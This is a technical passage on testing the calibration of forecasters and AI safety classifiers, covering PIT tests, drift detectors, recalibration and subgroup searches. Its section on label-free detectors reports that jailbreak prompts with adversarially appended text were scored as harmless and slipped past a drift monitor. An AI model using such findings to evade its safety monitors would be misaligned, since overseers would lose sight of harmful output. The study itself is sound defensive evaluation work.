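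To find out, staff could also review a random 90 of the 900. If the 2% is right, the sample would contain six or more harmful commands only about 1% of the time. If the true share is 10%, that would happen about 90% of the time. Random checks are not always possible, because if a monitor blocks a command, nobody may ever learn what it would have done.

### Detectors that need few or no labels

Because labels are slow and expensive to obtain, some detectors instead track changes in a system's inputs, scores or internal state. Two studies from 2026 tested such detectors on safety classifiers, which count as monitors here because they estimate whether a prompt or reply is harmful.

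*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a detector that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. The detector raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two empirical CDFs exceeds a threshold set on harmless prompts. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, mostly harmful ones such as reworded requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The 800 runs covered every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change, 20 random seeds and two window lengths.

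The detector raised an alarm in every run, but in 106 runs it either did so before the change or also raised an alarm on a matching stream without a change. The average delay with the shorter window was about 40 prompts. False-alarm rates over 500 harmless prompts ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

These results don't measure how well the detector finds faults in a classifier, because even a good classifier's scores should change when harmful prompts replace harmless ones. Harmless changes can also cause alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on similar traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

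A classifier can also be badly wrong without any visible change in its scores. Leong used 22 harmful prompts that one classifier called safe because an automatic search had added text to them. The classifier scored most of them at about 0.01, much as it scored harmless prompts, and the detector missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. The small number of prompts was part of the reason, since the detector noticed them in only 14 of 40 runs even with another classifier that gave them an average score of 0.78.

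In the extreme case of Example A, confidence is always 85%, so a detector that uses only confidence scores can never raise an alarm. A classifier that correctly lowered its confidence from 98% to 72% in hard periods would trigger the detector.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train a small model to estimate, from a safety classifier's internal activations, the probability that the classifier's verdict agrees with the operator's policy. An AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, provides the training labels. After training, the detector needs no labels. It counts how often the estimates are low, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and raises an alarm if the counts stay above their usual level.

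In each of 100 test runs, Sandoval and Topcu started with 2,000 ordinary items. They then added items from a category of harm that the small model had not seen in training, raising the share of these items steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They also tested a detector that compares the classifier's scores, as Leong's does.

| Detector | Runs with an alarm | Median share of added items at the alarm | False alarms on unchanged streams |
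|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated correctness | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

The difference in the median share corresponds to about 1,200 items. Sandoval and Topcu set both thresholds to allow false alarms in up to 30% of unchanged streams, but the actual rates differed so much that the table doesn't show which detector would be faster at the same false-alarm rate.

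The activations contain information about errors that the scores lack. When the small model could read only the classifier's score, it caught a smaller share of the harmful items that the classifier had missed. The gap ranged from 9 to 49 percentage points across the combinations of classifier and data that Sandoval and Topcu tested. The classifier had confidently labeled many of the missed items "safe", so their scores gave little sign of an error.

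Still, the detector tests for a change in estimated correctness, and the estimates rely on what the small model learned from earlier labels. Sandoval and Topcu warn that it can miss a fall in accuracy that leaves the counts unchanged. In another experiment, they added several categories of harm one after another and treated the new mixture as normal after each successful repair. Two of the five sequences ended with a category that caused no alarm. Only an alarm led to a review, so there were no labels to show whether the classifier handled those items correctly. Reviewing a small random sample even without an alarm would provide that evidence, along with the outcomes needed to test residuals and PIT values.

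## What a system can hide while passing both tests

A system's forecasts may ignore most of what anyone could have known about the outcomes, even if every outcome arrives promptly and the system's PIT values pass both a uniformity test and an independence test. Between 2007 and 2011, statisticians and econometricians disagreed about how much this matters. Much of the disagreement concerns where a forecaster's useful information comes from.

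### Four forecasters with flat histograms

The dispute began with the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues that includes the climatological forecaster. On each of 10,000 occasions, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In a weather forecast, μ would stand for everything known about the atmosphere from the latest observations. Four forecasters predict each outcome.

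| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Normal with centre μ and variance 1 |
| Climatological | Normal with centre 0 and variance 2, every time |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, one centred on μ and the other on μ + 1 or μ − 1, depending on a coin toss |
| Hamill's | One of three normal distributions at random: centre μ + ½ and variance 1, centre μ − ½ and variance 1, or centre μ and variance 1.69 |

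The last forecaster is named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who published a similar example in 2001. Every forecast from it and from the unfocused forecaster is wrong, yet all four PIT histograms look flat.

The climatological forecaster's histogram is flat for the same reason as example B's, while the unfocused forecaster's is flat because its errors cancel. When μ = 0 and the coin toss adds the distribution centred on 1, the forecast's median is 0.5, and 69% of outcomes fall below it. If the toss adds the distribution centred on −1 instead, the median is −0.5, and 31% of outcomes fall below it, so on average 50% of outcomes fall below the forecast's median.

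The same thing happens at every other level. The two possible forecasts have the CDFs

$$F_+(x)=\tfrac12\bigl[\Phi(x)+\Phi(x-1)\bigr],\qquad F_-(x)=\tfrac12\bigl[\Phi(x)+\Phi(x+1)\bigr],$$

and F₋ is F₊ moved one unit to the left. So if F₊ puts probability u below the point x, F₋ puts probability u below x − 1. The true distribution puts Φ(x) below the first point and Φ(x − 1) below the second. Their average is F₊(x), which is u.

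In Hamill's case the cancellation is only approximate. Gneiting and colleagues describe a master forecaster who assigns each task to one of three students, all of whom make flawed forecasts.

| Student's fault | Outcomes below the stated 10th percentile |
|---|---|
| Centre too high | 21.7% |
| Centre too low | 3.7% |
| Spread too wide | 4.8% |
| Average | 10.1% |

The pooled frequencies never differ from the stated probabilities by more than 0.0032. With 10,000 forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects only if the gap exceeds 0.0136. Lowering that critical value to 0.0032 would take about 180,000 forecasts.

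Independence tests can't tell the four forecasters apart either, even with a longer record. The computer draws μ afresh each time, so nothing about one occasion helps to predict the next, and all four forecasters produce independent PIT values.

Gneiting and colleagues called the result "disconcerting" and proposed two additions to the PIT. The first compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. It exposes the unfocused forecaster, whose average forecast has a variance of 2.5 when the outcomes have a variance of 2, and Hamill's forecaster, whose average forecast has a variance of about 2.4. But it can't expose the climatological forecaster, which issues the distribution of all the outcomes every time. The second addition, sharpness, addresses that case by favoring the calibrated forecaster with the most concentrated distributions, but an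 evaluator with only one system has nothing to compare it with.

### The reply from time-series forecasting

Mitchell and Wallis (2011) replied in *Evaluating Density Forecasts: Forecast Combinations, Model Mixtures, Calibration and Sharpness* that the simulation has "unrealistic features". Inflation, output and most other series that economists forecast are persistent, so their past helps to predict their future. A forecaster who ignores part of that past leaves a pattern in the PIT values. Mitchell and Wallis therefore require both uniformity and independence, which they call complete calibration, and conclude that a separate sharpness criterion is unnecessary.

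They support this with an example that Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, restates and extends. Each outcome depends on the previous two:

$$Y_t=\phi_1Y_{t-1}+\phi_2Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,1).$$

The ideal forecaster uses both earlier outcomes and issues a normal distribution with variance 1. Of the two others, the first uses only the latest outcome, and the second, whose data arrive a step late, uses only the one before it. Both issue the correct distribution given the single value they use, so their PIT values are uniform and their histograms are flat in all four versions of the example. The table shows how often the Berkowitz test rejected each forecaster in 500 simulated records of 150 outcomes.

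| φ₁, φ₂ | Forecast variance, latest outcome only | Forecast variance, earlier outcome only | Rejections, latest only | Rejections, earlier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.6 | 1.56 | 4.52 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15, 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 17% | 30% |
| 0, 0.95 | 10.26 | 1 | 99% | 5.6% |
| −0.5, 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 62% | 97% |

In the third row, the latest outcome doesn't help predict the next one, so the forecaster who relies on it issues the long-run distribution every time. This climatological forecaster has a variance ten times larger than necessary, and the test rejects it in 99% of records. The other forecaster in that row is the ideal one, and the test rejects it in about 5% of records, as a 5% test should.

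The Berkowitz test reaches 99% in the third row by detecting the persistence indirectly. It checks for correlation between the normal scores of neighbouring PIT values, and the true correlation between neighbours in this row is zero. But outcomes two steps apart have a correlation of 0.95, so the odd- and even-numbered outcomes each drift slowly. The mean and variance of the 150 scores, which the test also checks, can therefore end up far from 0 and 1. The result would not show which earlier outcome the forecaster had neglected.

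The second row is more important for the argument. Persistence is weak there, and the test usually fails to detect either forecaster, but their variances are only 2% to 4% above the ideal, so they lose very little. Wallis notes that with no persistence all the forecasts would be identical, so in this example a fault that the test had no chance of finding would do no harm to the forecasts.

That holds in Mitchell and Wallis's example because past outcomes are the only information anyone has. In the 2007 simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the information about μ comes from outside the record of outcomes, so removing persistence doesn't affect it, and the ideal forecast still has half the variance of the climatological forecast. Both examples are sound, but they describe different situations. A central bank that forecasts inflation from past inflation is closer to Mitchell and Wallis's example.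 A classifier that reads a support ticket is closer to the 2007 simulation, because much of the available information about the ticket's difficulty is in its text.

Wallis gives a reason not to rank systems by their histograms. Combining the two partial forecasts, each with a flat histogram, produces a forecast with a humped one, because the combination is too widely spread given both earlier outcomes. The combination can still be a better forecast than either component. In the fourth row of the table, a test that compares forecasts directly with the ideal one rejected the two components in 46% and 93% of records, but rejected one of the combinations, a normalised geometric average of the two densities, in only 25%.

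### Calibration relative to an information set

Tsyplakov objected to both sides in 2011, arguing that calibration is about conditioning and that independence over time is only one consequence. A forecast is ideal for an information set Ω if it is the true distribution of the outcome given Ω. For continuous outcomes, this means the PIT value U is uniform given Ω, so knowing Ω does not help predict whether U will be high or low, or close to the middle or far from it.

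If a forecaster uses only past outcomes, uniformity and independence of the PIT values together establish that the forecasts are ideal for that information, as Tsyplakov concedes to Mitchell and Wallis. Once a forecaster can also use other variables, the two properties are necessary but no longer sufficient. Tsyplakov writes that Mitchell and Wallis acknowledge this but still call the two properties "complete" calibration. Strähl and Ziegel also conclude that when forecasters know more than past outcomes, independent uniform PIT values give only limited information about the quality of their forecasts.

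For a deployed system, three choices of Ω matter most:

- The forecast itself. If U is uniform given the forecast, the forecast is auto-calibrated, so no relabelling of the stated distributions could improve them.
- Past outcomes. If U is uniform given every possible history, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform.
- All inputs, meaning the contents of the present case together with past outcomes and the forecast itself. This is the demand that confidence should follow difficulty as far as anyone could know it.

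The last condition implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other or the last condition, as the forecasters so far illustrate.

| Forecaster | U uniform given the forecast | U uniform given past outcomes | U uniform given all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climatological | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfocused | No | Yes | No |
| Hamill's | No | Almost | No |
| Example B, long periods | Yes | No | No |

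Grouping forecasts by their stated uncertainty, as Valentin recommends, makes the miscalibration of Hamill's forecaster easy to detect. Its 90% intervals contain 97% of outcomes when it states the wider spread and 86% when it states the narrower one.

The unfocused forecaster is harder to detect. Suppose its forecast is an equal mixture of distributions centred on 1 and 2. Either μ, the true state of the weather, is 1 and the coin toss added the distribution above it, or μ is 2 and the toss added the one below. Values of μ near zero are more common, so μ is 1 in 82% of such cases, but the forecast gives both distributions equal weight. An evaluator can see this error only by grouping occasions with similar forecasts. Grouping them by μ doesn't expose it, because the effects of the two possible toss outcomes still cancel for any given μ. Strähl and Ziegel therefore advise evaluators to include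 the forecast under test in the information they condition on.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a uniform randomised PIT is equivalent to auto-calibration, so a classifier can't have one without the other, as the unfocused forecaster can. But it can still ignore changes in difficulty by always giving the same probability, as the climatological forecaster does. Gneiting and Resin call auto-calibration the universal standard of reliability for such outcomes, and example A meets it exactly with a constant 85%.

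Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that seeking the sharpest calibrated forecast leads to the ideal one. Tsyplakov shows that this is true if "calibrated" means auto-calibrated. Of all auto-calibrated forecasts that use Ω, the ideal one is sharpest on average. Flat histograms alone are too weak a condition to guarantee this. But Tsyplakov agrees with Mitchell and Wallis that sharpness isn't needed as a separate criterion, since proper scoring rules already reward it together with calibration.

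### A dependence that ordinary tests miss

Tsyplakov also questions how much a passed independence test proves even when past outcomes are the only information. The theorem of Diebold and colleagues concerns independence in the full sense, while a practical test looks for particular patterns, such as autocorrelation. Tsyplakov constructs a series in which each outcome almost determines the next, but in a way that ordinary tests can't see:

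1. Convert the latest outcome X, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, to a uniform number Φ(X).
2. Fold it to get |2Φ(X) − 1|, multiply by a large whole number K, and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is again uniform.
3. Convert this back to a normal value, and multiply by √(1 − λ), where λ is a small number. This is the centre μ of the next outcome's distribution.
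4. Draw the next outcome from a normal distribution with centre μ and variance λ.

Each new outcome also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the series can continue indefinitely. With K = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, two nearly identical outcomes lead to very different next outcomes.

| Latest outcome | Folded value × 1,000 | Part after the decimal point | Centre of the next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 382.925 | 0.925 | 1.43 |
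| 0.501 | 383.629 | 0.629 | 0.33 |

Someone who knows the rule can forecast the next outcome with a standard deviation of 0.1. To someone who doesn't, the outcomes look like unrelated draws from a normal distribution, so they would forecast a standard deviation of 1 every time. That forecaster's PIT values are uniform but not independent. The theorem therefore still holds, but a change of only 0.0005 in one value moves the centre of the next through its whole range. The autocorrelations of U, its square and its folded version average over thousands of these cycles and are practically zero.

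Tsyplakov admits that the example is artificial and unrelated to real forecasting problems, and an evaluator is unlikely to meet anything so extreme. But example B has a mild form of the same problem, because its autocorrelation appears in the folded PIT, V, but not in U. Passing a test rules out only the patterns the test is designed to detect, so the evaluator needs some idea of which patterns to test for.

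### Difficulty that doesn't persist

Example B supports Mitchell and Wallis if its easy and hard periods are long, because V then has an autocorrelation of 0.26. The same cases could instead come in random order, each with a visible sign of its difficulty, such as a storm warning on days when electricity demand is erratic. B would not use these signs or any other information.

The autocorrelation of V falls to zero, and B becomes ideal relative to past outcomes, because they no longer contain anything useful for forecasting. But for anyone who can see the warnings, B's forecasts are as bad as before. B's 90% interval always runs from −1.92 to 1.92, while a forecaster who used the warnings would give one from −0.82 to 0.82 on easy days and from −2.47 to 2.47 on hard ones.

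The test gradually loses power as the order of cases moves from long periods of one kind towards random order. Suppose each case has probability s of being the same kind as the previous one. The lag-1 autocorrelation of V is then 0.26 × (2s − 1), and a single-lag test at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting the fault after the following numbers of forecasts.

| Chance that the next case is of the same kind | Average length of a period | Autocorrelation of V | Forecasts needed |
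|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0.26 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.21 | 90 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 0.10 | 350 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1,400 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 0.03 | 5,600 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | No number is enough |

B's coverage of hard outcomes is 80% in every row. The rows differ only in how much an evaluator can learn from the order of the record.

Example A also passes Christoffersen's test, and every other test that uses only earlier outcomes, if hard tickets arrive at random among easy ones. But if the hard tickets are, say, the ones written in an unusual language, the company could have used the text alone to identify the tickets whose answers are right 72% of the time. A service that handles requests from thousands of unrelated customers may well be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

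Strähl and Ziegel give a continuous version of this case. The outcome is normally distributed, with a variance that changes on every occasion. One forecaster knows the variance. The other knows only a parameter of the variance's distribution, and so issues a t distribution. Both forecasts are ideal given what each forecaster knows, and both have uniform PIT values. Strähl and Ziegel simulated 10,000 occasions and sorted the second forecaster's PIT values into three groups by the true variance. The groups showed that this forecaster was missing information about the variance. Examining the PIT values in order could not have shown this, because the occasions were independent.

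### Forecasts adjusted to pass

Operators often adjust a system's output to improve its calibration. This can make the forecasts more useful, but a pass may then be only weak evidence about the underlying system.

A fixed adjustment changes neither running example. Recalibrating A replaces each stated probability with the fraction of answers given that probability that were right. All 1,000 answers received 85%, and 850 were right, so the probability stays at 85%. For a forecast of a number, *Time-Varying Recalibration* replaces the CDF F(y) with τ(F(y)), where τ is an increasing function from [0, 1] to itself. The best fixed τ is the CDF of the pooled PIT values. In example B, these pooled values are uniform, so τ(u) = u and the forecast doesn't change.

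If τ can change over time, it can in principle repair B completely. In an easy period the right τ is the CDF of the PIT values from easy periods, and applying it turns B's mixture into the true distribution. The difficulty lies in finding out which period it is. Suppose an operator replaces A's constant 85% with the share of right answers among the last 20. When a hard period begins, the stated confidence is still about 98%, and it falls only as errors arrive:

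| Hard answers so far | Average stated confidence | True accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |
| 10 | 85% | 72% | 13 points |
| 20 | 72% | 72% | 0 |

Over the first 20 hard answers, A with this layer is overconfident by nearly 14 points on average, slightly more than without it. Over a hard period of 50 answers, the average is about 5.5 points, so the layer is worth having for periods of that length but not for periods of 20 or fewer. If the tickets arrive in random order, the layer does harm. The next answer always has an 85% chance of being right, but the stated confidence varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 8 points and reaches 100% after 20 right answers in a row.

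*Time-Varying Recalibration* measured such a delay in its simulation with alternating periods, where the forecasts combined 20 models. (The periods cancelled each other less completely than in example B, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected uniformity in all ten repetitions.) When the models began to disagree widely, the combined forecast became much too wide. An adjustment that learned only from past PIT values barely improved the forecast for at least 30 steps after such a change. A second version also fed the shape of the current forecast to a small neural network. It improved the average log score by about 0.2 from the first step, because the combined forecast widens as soon as the models disagree, before any outcome arrives.

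The second version works because the forecast itself contains a sign of trouble. The forecasts of A and B never change shape, so for them this version would need some other sign, such as the storm warning or the language of the ticket.

Adjustment can also replace one failure with another. In a different simulation, where the level of the series jumped at random, the study tested 12 versions of the combined forecast, which differed in how quickly they discounted the models' past performance. Before adjustment, an average of 7.1 of the 12 passed the Ljung–Box test for autocorrelation in the PIT values. None passed after adjustment with one family of adaptive maps, while a fixed map left the number nearly unchanged. An adaptive map depends on recent PIT values, so it can carry their pattern into the next ones.

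The study's forecasts of US inflation show how someone who saw only the uniformity tests and the Berkowitz test could wrongly believe that adjustment had solved the problem. Before adjustment, all 12 versions failed three of the four uniformity tests and the Berkowitz test. After adjustment by any of six methods, all 12 passed all of these tests. But every version, adjusted or not, failed the Ljung–Box test at lags one to four.

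### Passing without knowledge

A system can pass both tests on forecasts of numbers without any knowledge of what it is forecasting. Before each outcome, it can draw a random number r between 0 and 1, then issue a forecast that puts probability r far below any possible outcome and probability 1 − r far above. For tomorrow's temperature, a draw of 0.37 would give a 37% chance of something near −500 degrees and a 63% chance of something near +500. The forecast probability below the actual temperature is always r, so U = r. The PIT values are therefore uniform and independent for any process, and no bet on them can be profitable on average. Anyone who looks at a single forecast will reject it, but the PIT tests don't involve inspecting individual forecasts, which is a good reason to combine them with a check that does.

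Less absurd methods also achieve calibration on average without a model of the outcomes. The quantile tracker, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows one level of the distribution. Suppose it should issue a value that demand stays at or below 90% of the time. After each outcome above the value, it raises an offset by 0.9 steps. After each outcome at or below it, it lowers the offset by 0.1 steps. In general, for a level α and a step size η,

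$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(c_t-\alpha),$$

where θ is the offset added to some base forecast, and c is 1 if the outcome was at or below the issued value and 0 otherwise. Adding up these updates over T steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t-\alpha=\frac{\theta_1-\theta_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

If the base forecast never misses by more than R, the offset stays bounded. Once the offset exceeds R, every outcome falls below the issued value, which pushes the offset back down, and the reverse happens below −R. So the right side shrinks towards zero as T grows. With R = 10, a step size of 1 and a starting offset of zero, the observed frequency is within 1.1 percentage points of 90% after 1,000 outcomes. This result holds however the outcomes arise, even if an opponent picks them to defeat the method, and even if the base forecast is always zero.

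Running a separate tracker for each level can produce contradictory values, such as a 50% value above the 60% value. On weekly forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19, this happened at 87% of time steps. Sorting the values afterwards fixes the order but can destroy the calibration. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, solve this by keeping two sets of offsets. The hidden set may be out of order, so the method issues the closest ordered values, then updates the hidden set according to whether the issued values covered the outcome. They prove that the share of outcomes covered at each level converges to the stated level for any sequence with bounded errors, including when outcomes arrive with a fixed delay.

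With nine levels from 10% to 90% and a step size of one tenth of R, the bound guarantees errors below 5 percentage points only after about 6.5 million outcomes, but the method does far better in practice. Ding and colleagues applied it to 15 teams' COVID-19 forecasts for 50 states, with records of 68 to 152 weeks. Averaged over the states, calibration improved for every team, and most teams' remaining error was close to zero. The quantile loss, a measure of overall accuracy, stayed about the same or improved slightly.

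The method guarantees a uniform PIT at a finite list of levels, over the long run. Ding and colleagues say that this is weaker than auto-calibration or any other conditional notion of calibration, which they leave to future work. The guarantee holds with both small and large steps, though the forecasts would behave differently. If the method started from example B's forecasts and took very small steps, it would leave them almost unchanged, with 80% coverage in hard periods. With larger steps, it would follow long periods after a delay.

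For yes-or-no outcomes, Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer proved a much stronger result in 2005. *Good Randomized Sequential Probability Forecasting Is Always Possible* shows that a forecaster can pass any given battery of statistical tests without knowing anything about the process that produces the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues describe the setting as a game with three players. Forecaster states a probability p, Sceptic bets against it, and Reality chooses the outcome, which has no true probability.

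The simplest version of the argument assumes that Sceptic has to reveal in advance how the bet will depend on p, and that the bet changes smoothly with p. Write s(p) for the number of tickets Sceptic buys, where a ticket costs p and pays 1 if the event happens. A negative number means selling tickets. Sceptic gains

$$s(p)\,(y-p),$$

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Forecaster looks for a p at which s(p) = 0, so that Sceptic gains nothing. If there is none, s has the same sign everywhere. Forecaster then states 1 if Sceptic always buys and 0 if Sceptic always sells, and again Sceptic can't gain. To pass many tests at once, Forecaster treats their bets as one combined bet. The combined wealth never grows, so none of the tests can build up strong evidence.

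Suppose Sceptic bets that example A's answers will be right. If 19 of the last 20 were right, Sceptic buys 0.95 − p units of the bet, where p is Forecaster's stated probability. If Forecaster keeps stating the usual 85%, the bet tends to win in an easy period. Stating 95% reduces the bet to zero, so Forecaster can pass this test without reading a ticket or learning why some are hard.

If the bet may jump as p changes, a forecaster who names a single probability can fail. Reality can make the event happen whenever p is below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 0.5. The randomisation in the title addresses this. Forecaster chooses at random between probabilities just below and just above 0.5, and Reality has to decide before seeing the draw.

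A pass obtained this way still has some value to users, since over long periods the stated probability follows the recent frequency of right answers. But it reflects only the information the tests used. If hard tickets arrive at random and Sceptic bets only on past outcomes, Forecaster can state 85% every time. If Sceptic can also see a sign of difficulty in each ticket, Sceptic will buy different numbers of bets at 85% on easy and hard tickets, and Forecaster can avoid losing only by changing the probability with the difficulty.

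## Testing against a measured signal of difficulty

An operator often has information about a case beyond past outcomes. For a support ticket, this could include its length, topic and hour of arrival, and whether a second model agrees with the first one's answer. If any of these indicates difficulty, an evaluator can check whether confidence follows it. The check works even if hard tickets arrive at random among easy ones, in which case independence tests would detect nothing.

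### The general condition

A forecast distribution implies an expected value for anything that depends on the outcome. Tsyplakov uses this fact to state a single condition that covers most calibration tests. Let m be a quantity that depends on the outcome, and μ the expected value that the forecast implies for it. The forecast is ideal for an information set Ω if and only if

$$E\bigl[(m-\mu)\,h(\Omega)\bigr]=0 \quad\text{for every } m \text{ and every function } h.$$

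The error in forecasting any such quantity must be uncorrelated with everything computable from Ω. The condition on the residuals of frozen models is the special case in which m is a yes-or-no outcome. Other choices of m and h give the other tests.

| Forecast error, m − μ | Function h | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 for whether U ≤ u, minus u | Always 1 | Uniformity of the PIT |
| V − ½ | The previous value of V − ½ | Independence of the folded PIT |
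| Y − p | The previous residual | One-lag test on residuals |
| Y − p or V − ½ | Length, topic, hour, disagreement between models | Test against a difficulty signal |

The evaluator must use a signal that was available when the system made the forecast. The number of messages it took to resolve a ticket doesn't qualify. Wrong answers lead to longer exchanges, so this number would correlate with the residuals of even an ideal forecaster.

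### Example A with the periods known

Example A gives every answer an 85% chance of being right, but is right 98% of the time in easy periods and 72% in hard ones. Let the label D be +1 in easy periods and −1 in hard ones. The residual averages +0.13 when D = 1 and −0.13 when D = −1, so its covariance with D is 0.13. The residual has variance 0.1275 and D has variance 1, so the correlation is

$$\frac{0.13}{\sqrt{0.1275}}\approx 0.364.$$

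A test at the 5% level needs about 29 answers to have an even chance of detecting this, since 0.364 × √N = 1.96 when N ≈ 29.

The one-lag test on residuals needs about 220 answers because it uses the previous residual in place of the label. Each residual has a correlation of only 0.364 with the period, so the correlation between two neighbouring residuals is 0.364² ≈ 0.13. The test that uses the label needs 29 answers regardless of the order of the tickets, so 29 are still enough when hard tickets arrive at random, provided the operator can recognise them. In that case, no number of answers is enough for the one-lag test.

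In example B, the folded PIT correlates at 0.51 with the period label, so about 15 forecasts give an even chance of detection. The ordinary PIT is uncorrelated with the label.

The choice of h can matter as much as the choice of m. In the earlier example, the monitor's residuals for items marked 90% and items marked 10% have opposite signs and cancel within each period, so they have no correlation with the period label. If the evaluator reverses the sign of the label for items marked 10%, the correlation is 0.27, and about 54 items give an even chance of detection.

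### Imperfect signals

Real signals identify hard cases only some of the time. Suppose a signal matches the true label in example A with probability a in both easy and hard periods, and contains no other information about the outcome. Its correlation with the true label is 2a − 1, so the number of answers needed is 29/(2a − 1)².

| Signal matches the true label | Answers needed for an even chance |
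|---|---|
| 100% | 29 |
| 90% | 45 |
| 80% | 81 |
| 70% | 180 |
| 60% | 720 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

By this measure, the previous residual is about as good as a label that is right 68% of the time. A fairly crude signal, such as whether two models disagree, can therefore be more useful than the record of past outcomes.

A simple correlation can also miss an informative signal. If very short and very long tickets are both hard, length may not correlate with the residual, but distance from the typical length will. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible test. It takes pairs of prompts, multiplies the two residuals together, and weights each product by how similar the prompts are. The average is positive if similar prompts tend to have errors in the same direction. Autocorrelation works the same way, but weights pairs by closeness in time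 instead of similarity of content.

The evaluator still has to decide which features count towards similarity. Dey and colleagues simulated two subgroups whose errors cancelled at every stated probability. Their test detected the errors when it used the subgroup as a feature, but not when it used only the stated probability. Answers to the same prompt often share mistakes, so the test averages within each prompt and multiplies only across prompts.

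A signal unrelated to difficulty usually detects nothing, but one that changes slowly can mislead. Suppose the evaluator of example A tests whether the residuals depend on which of two staff teams is on duty. The teams have no effect on the answers, but their shifts last about 50 answers on average, similar to the easy and hard periods. A few long shifts may overlap with hard periods by chance. If both shifts and periods vary randomly in length, a test at the 5% level would reject about a third of the time, and more data would not lower that rate. A's confidence does have a fault, but the staff teams don't cause it. To avoid this error, the evaluator can calculate the standard error from blocks of answers much longer than a typical period, instead of treating each answer as independent.

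### Grouping by stated uncertainty

The system's own confidence is the only signal that every evaluator has. Valentin sorts forecasts by their predicted spread, divides them into three to ten groups of equal size, and tests each group separately. No forecast is in more than one group, so the tests are independent if the outcomes are, and the Bonferroni correction then loses almost no power.

Testing small groups separately reduces power. With 365 forecasts in five groups, each test has 73 forecasts and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects only if coverage falls short by at least 18 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for the whole year.

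This method can detect a fault even if confidence barely moves. The classifier from the earlier comparison states 76% confidence on easy questions and 74% on hard ones, but its true accuracy is 90% and 60%. The two-point difference is far too small to be useful to someone who takes the probabilities at face value, but sorting by confidence still separates the easy questions from the hard ones perfectly, and about 37 answers give an even chance of detecting the fault.

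The forecasts in examples A and B don't differ in a way that would let us sort them. Splitting them at random doesn't help, because the errors cancel within each random group as they do in the whole stream. Tests that regress a forecast's score on its predicted spread have the same limit. Strähl and Ziegel note that these tests need at least two different predicted variances.

### Searching for a miscalibrated subgroup

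An operator may have hundreds of features and not know which ones matter. Testing them all at the 5% level would almost guarantee false alarms. The same problem arises if someone looks through the data, picks the most striking pattern and tests only that one.

When the evaluator corrects for searching many signals, the number of answers needed grows much more slowly than the number of signals. If the evaluator of example A tests 20 signals and one of them is the true period label, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of answers needed from 29 to about 69. With 1,000 signals it is about 124. But the evaluator must list the signals in advance, and the fault may depend on a combination of features that nobody thought to include.

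Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, let a learning algorithm find the combination. Their null hypothesis is that the stated probability is never wrong by more than a tolerance δ for any kind of case. To look for cases where the true probability is higher than stated, they proceed as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts. On the first, train several models to predict the residual from the features and the stated probability.
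2. On the second part, sort the cases by predicted residual, from largest to smallest.
3. Go down the list and add up the actual residuals, after subtracting δ from each and weighting it by the predicted residual. Record the highest total that any of the models reaches.
4. Simulate new outcomes many times as if the true probability were always δ above the stated one, and repeat step 3 on each set. Reject if the real total is above 95% of the simulated ones.

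If a miscalibrated subgroup exists and a model has roughly identified it, its members come near the top of the list and the total climbs before levelling off or falling. An early peak indicates a small subgroup. The simulation in step 4 repeats the search for the highest total, so the critical value accounts for this search. Feng and colleagues prove that the number of candidate models affects the test's power only through its logarithm. They also give a version that rotates the two parts of the data, which uses all the cases but guarantees the false-alarm rate only for large samples.

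In their simulations, this test detected faults more often than five alternatives, and the alternatives that grouped cases only by stated probability did worst. The type of model also mattered. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were good at finding the faults of a logistic regression but not those of another random forest, which had already used the patterns that such models can learn.

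Feng and colleagues also tested two real classifiers with a tolerance of 5 points. One predicted unplanned returns to a San Francisco hospital within 30 days and overestimated the risk for a small group of patients. The other predicted whether online comments were toxic and underestimated the risk for a wide range of comments. For both classifiers, the stated probability was the most useful feature for finding the errors. The second most useful was the patient's number of contacts with the hospital for the first classifier, and whether the comment concerned Black identities for the second.

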